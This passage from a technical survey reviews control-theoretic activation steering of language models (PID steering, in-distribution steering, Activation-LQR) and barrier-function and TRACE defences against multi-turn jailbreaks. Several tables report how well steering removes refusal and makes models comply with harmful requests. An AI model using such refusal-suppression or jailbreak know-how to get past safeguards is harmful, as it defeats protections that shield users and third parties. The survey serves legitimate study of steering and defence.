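Adding one word ("Since" for the smaller model, "to" for the larger) worked almost as well as steering. Steering probably acts mainly by changing the first few words, which influence everything the model writes next. Every prompt gets the same schedule, so the gain does not depend on a model of the hidden states. Xie also reports results for the best value of $k$ on each dataset, so the steered results are somewhat inflated.

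The extra computation is negligible. The experiments did not cover refusal, but a correction that decays over time might suit chat models that answer immediately, since they refuse or comply within a few words.

### Strength set from the present state

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets a new steering strength for every token and layer. It records hidden states from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, reduces their dimension with principal component analysis, and finds a region that contains 95 per cent of them. It then uses the largest strength that keeps the steered state inside that region.

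Suppose the desired states have scores between 3 and 7, and the steering vector raises the score by 2. A state with a score of 1 can take three times the vector, while a state with a score of 5 can take it only once. In several dimensions, the method measures distance in a way that allows for greater spread in some directions than in others:

$$d(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the desired states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. If no push along the vector reaches the region, the method uses the one that comes closest. Like manifold steering, the method is meant to keep states close to those the model normally produces, but it still moves them in a straight line. A formula gives the strength of the push directly, so the method needs no search while the model runs.

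Vogels and colleagues compared it with constant addition and with MERA, which pushes the score up to a fixed threshold. The table shows their free-text results, averaged over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. "Corrected" is the share of unwanted answers that steering fixed. A negative value is the share of good answers that it spoiled. Perplexity is lower for text that a language model rates as more probable.

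| Method | Refusal, corrected | Refusal, perplexity | Short-term reward, corrected | Short-term reward, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| Constant, strength 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Constant, strength 1.5 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| MERA | −0.22 | 14.5 | 0.49 | 3.7 |

For refusal, a constant push of the right size did almost as well as the adaptive method and produced more fluent text. For a preference for short-term rewards, adapting the strength seems to have helped a great deal, but the constant push may have been too weak. In Gemma 2 2B, the average strength over layers and tokens was 0.33 for the adaptive method and 0.08 for the constant one. For refusal, the averages were much closer, at 0.12 and 0.08. A fairer baseline would be a constant push at the same layers and with the same average strength as the adaptive method.

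MERA shows that adapting the steering strength can also do harm. Vogels and colleagues calibrated its threshold on a spam-detection task, and on refusal the method often steered so strongly that the text became incoherent.

### Why a proportional correction leaves a gap

A feedback controller measures how far a system is from its target and corrects it accordingly. In the simplest kind, proportional control, the correction is a fixed multiple of the gap. Suppose a score keeps 80 per cent of its value at each step, and a controller adds 0.4 times the gap to a target of 1:

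$$s_{t+1} = 0.8\,s_t + 0.4\,(1 - s_t)$$

The score settles at 0.67, where it loses 0.13 at each step and the controller adds 0.13 back. The controller can't close the gap because it adds to the score only while there is a gap. Raising the multiple from 0.4 to 1 would make the score settle at 0.83, but it would swing above and below that value first.

An integral term adds a multiple of the sum of all earlier gaps. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 times that sum, starting from a score of 0.

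| Step | Proportional only | With integral term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 1 |

At the end, the gap is zero but the sum of past gaps is 2, so the integral term still adds back the 0.2 that the score loses at each step. The sum also makes the score overshoot its target before settling. If the sum were multiplied by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the score would peak at 1.23.

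A derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing and weakens the push when the gap is closing quickly. This can reduce overshoot, but not in every system. In this example, adding 0.2 times the latest change in the gap leaves the peak at 1.24.

### PID steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this idea with layers as the steps. They treat the difference-in-means vector at layer $k$, $r(k)$, as the average gap between the states they want and the states they have. Adding a multiple of $r(k)$ at each layer is then proportional control. They interpret directional ablation in the same way, because it also uses only the present layer's vector. Their method, PID steering, adds the other two terms:

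$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\,\big(r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

Here $u(k)$ is the steering vector, and the three constants set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

To show why a gap remains, they approximate each layer by a linear rule for the average gap $e$:

$$e(k+1) = A(k)\,\big(e(k) - u(k)\big) + w(k)$$

The matrix $A(k)$ contains the layer's average derivatives, and $w(k)$ is a disturbance caused by differences between prompts. If the disturbance settles at a nonzero value, proportional control generally leaves a gap proportional to it. The integral term can cancel the part of the disturbance that a push through the layer can reproduce. In Qwen 2.5 3B and an untrained 150-layer network, proportional control left part of the original gap. Adding the integral term removed the rest but caused a large overshoot, which the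 derivative term reduced.

The experimenter calculates $r(k)$ from training prompts in advance and uses the same vectors for every later prompt, so despite its name, the method does not use feedback while the model answers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore describes it as effectively open-loop. Running it takes little more computation than adding a constant vector at the same layers.

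Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Their main baseline, Mean-AcT, adds a difference-in-means vector at each layer. Its sequential version calculates each vector with the vectors at earlier layers already added. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Mean-AcT, each layer separately | 1.12 | 1.78 |
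| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PID, sequential | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Accounting for earlier pushes helped about as much as, or more than, the integral and derivative terms. The gain from those two terms was also similar in size to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5). Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.0 to 15.2 in Gemma and from 9.1 to 9.6 in Llama. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. Sequential Mean-AcT worsened both measures by similar amounts.

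Skifstad and colleagues later compared PID steering with Mean-AcT in six models. PID steering produced less toxic text in only two of them, by at most 0.12 percentage points. In two of the other four, however, Mean-AcT's text was much less fluent than PID's.

In their refusal test, Nguyen and colleagues took a method that rotates hidden states and replaced its difference-in-means vector with their own. Compliance with harmful requests rose by about 2 percentage points in four models and by 6 in Gemma 2 27B. The test used about 100 prompts, so 2 points is about two prompts. Scores on six short ability tests stayed within three points of those with the original vector. These results do not show a clear benefit from the control theory.

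### Are the layers nearly linear?

Activation-LQR, the method of Skifstad and colleagues, uses a model of each layer to plan the pushes. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear rules. Layers are not linear, so the method replaces each one with its best linear approximation near a typical state. If $\delta z_k$ is the state's deviation from a reference path at layer $k$ and $u_k$ is the push, then

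$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k$$

where $A_k$ is the layer's matrix of derivatives. The reference path is the average path of prompts with the desired property. Calculating these matrices is expensive, so it matters whether the matrix from one prompt also works for others. If a layer had the same derivatives everywhere, it would be exactly linear.

To check this, they calculated the matrices for 50 prompts at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They scored the matrices' similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing the few directions in which each matrix amplifies changes most. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. For prompts on the same topic, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Random matrices were much less alike, and three other models gave similar results.

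This is reasonable evidence for using one matrix per layer as an approximation. It also fits Jaca and colleagues' finding that small disturbances keep their proportions in the middle layers. But the measure gives most weight to the strongest directions, and refusal may not depend on those. A more relevant test would be to predict how a push along the refusal direction changes the next layer, then make the push and check the prediction.

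### Activation-LQR

The controller chooses pushes that minimise a total cost:

$$J = \delta z_T^{\top} Q_T\, \delta z_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\delta z_k^{\top} Q_k\, \delta z_k + u_k^{\top} R_k\, u_k\big)$$

Here $\delta z_k$ is the deviation from the target. The $Q$ matrices set the penalty for this deviation, and the $R$ matrices set the penalty for applying corrections. Larger values in $Q$ make the controller apply stronger corrections.

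An experimenter can use the model of the layers to work out where a push will have most effect. Suppose the experimenter wants to raise a final score by 1 while keeping the sum of the squared pushes small, and can push before or after a layer that doubles the score. Pushing only after the layer takes a push of 1, so the sum is 1. Pushing by 0.4 before and 0.2 after also raises the score by 1, but the sum is only 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. The experimenter couldn't find this better plan without knowing that the layer doubles the score.

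The target itself comes from a direction. At each layer, $v_k$ is the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_k$ is its original length. The target score is $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$, where the user chooses $\lambda$. The push is then

$$u_k = \big(\beta_k^* - v_k^{\top} z_k\big)\,K_k v_k$$

The bracket is the gap between the target score and the present one. The matrix $K_k$ comes from solving the cost problem backwards from the last layer. If the target is 6, the correction is $K_k v_k$ for a state with a score of 5 and $4K_k v_k$ for a state with a score of 2. Activation-LQR therefore uses both kinds of description, with a direction to define what it controls and a dynamical model to calculate the correction.

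The dynamical model contributes little while the language model runs, because $K_k v_k$ in the formula is a fixed vector for each layer and only the gap changes. If the penalty is the same in every direction, replacing each $A_k$ with the identity matrix would make the push point along $v_k$. Running the method with and without this replacement would test whether the dynamical model matters.

The plan covers one pass through the layers and restarts at every token, so it does not account for how a changed word will affect later text. This is a serious omission for reasoning models, where much of the effect of steering can come through the rewritten text.

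### Does the model of the layers help?

For comparison, Skifstad and colleagues give a PID controller, S-PID, the same targets and let it measure the gap to those targets while the model runs. S-PID adapts its strength but has no model of the layers.

Activation-LQR reduced toxic continuations from 3–5 per cent to at most 0.22 per cent in seven models with up to 32 billion parameters, and from 5.6 to 1.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. MMLU scores in the seven smaller models stayed within 1.3 points of the originals. Activation-LQR produced less toxicity than S-PID in seven of the eight models and the same amount in the other, but its perplexity was higher in five of the eight, so the lower toxicity may only reflect stronger steering. Its clearest advantage was in two small models, where S-PID's perplexity rose to 192 and 376 while Activation-LQR's was 12 and 22.

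The table compares the controllers at similar levels of toxicity, using results from a separate experiment with highly toxic prompts. For each controller, it shows the weakest setting that reduced toxicity to 2 per cent or less. Diversity is the share of word pairs that are distinct, which falls when text becomes repetitive.

| Model | Diversity, no steering | S-PID, toxicity | S-PID, diversity | Activation-LQR, toxicity | Activation-LQR, diversity |
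|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.8% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 1.0% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.63 | 1.2% | 0.33 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 | 1.0% | 0.63 | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.76 | 1.0% | 0.70 | 0.0% | 0.76 |

Activation-LQR kept the text more varied in four models, by a wide margin in two. S-PID did better on both measures in the two Gemma models. The settings are coarse, so small differences mean little, but the large ones suggest that planning through the layers can limit the damage from strong steering.

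In Qwen 2.5 32B, S-PID raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 79, and Activation-LQR raised it to 85. But scores on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, fell from 83 to 79 with S-PID and to 75 with Activation-LQR. The steering vectors came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the truthfulness test, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

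For refusal, the choice of tokens mattered more than how the layers were modelled. The next table gives the percentage of 104 harmful requests for which a classifier judged the attack successful.

| Model | Rotation, all tokens | S-PID | Activation-LQR, last token | Activation-LQR, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 76 | 84 | 86 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 | 80 | 71 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 88 | 86 | 91 |
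| Gemma 2 9B | 13 | 16 | 14 | 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78 | 65 | 69 | 97 |

Activation-LQR beat S-PID in only two of the five models when both were applied at the last token. Applying Activation-LQR at every token produced much larger gains, especially in Gemma, but the table has no all-token version of S-PID for comparison. The last-token version of Activation-LQR also removed refusal phrases from every reply in all five models, so counting those phrases would have made the steering look completely successful, even though Gemma gave harmful answers to only 14 per cent of requests.

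On a consumer graphics card, Activation-LQR slowed Llama 3 8B from 47 to 34 tokens a second and Qwen 2.5 14B from 32 to 22. S-PID was about as slow, while constant addition caused no measurable slowdown. The $K$ matrices used another 2 GB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.7 GB for the Qwen model. Much of this memory use seems avoidable when steering along one direction, because the formula needs only the vector $K_k v_k$ for each layer. Calculating the derivatives beforehand took about 4 GB on top of what the Qwen model itself used.

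### Barrier functions for conversations

A controller can also act on conversation turns. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user approaches a harmful request through a series of messages that each look harmless. Hu, Robey and Liu, in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, defend against this with a neural barrier function. A barrier function $B$ assigns a safety margin to each state, positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. For time that moves in steps, control engineers usually require

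$$B(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B(x_t)$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the margin is 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the next margin has to be at least 2. A message that would reduce it to 1 breaks the rule, although the conversation would still be inside the safe region. A fixed threshold at zero would allow that message.

In the neural version, a network learns the boundary from data. The defence filters conversations rather than adding a vector to hidden states, so it should not change the wording of replies it allows. Its main risk is blocking harmless requests.

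In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) compared this filter with five other existing defences and their own, using seven kinds of multi-turn attack. For their defence, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to assess the conversation in writing before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, considers an innocent and a hostile interpretation, and then answers, answers cautiously or declines. On average, attacks succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time without a defence, 31.4 per cent with the best existing defence and 14.5 per cent with TRACE. Attacks against the barrier function therefore succeeded at least 31.4 per cent of the time.

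TRACE works well without a rule for predicting the next state, so a conversation-level defence does not need one. In tests of excessive refusal, it complied with 93.3 per cent of requests. But it must write its assessment before every reply, which takes extra computation. The comparison also somewhat favours TRACE because its training included conversations from five of the seven attack methods, although the harmful requests in the test were new.

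This comparison cannot show whether the barrier function benefits from modelling change over time, because the defences differ in too many other ways. A direct test would apply the barrier rule and a fixed threshold to the same learned safety margin, with both set to block the same share of harmless conversations. If the barrier rule stopped more attacks, the improvement would come from using the change between turns.
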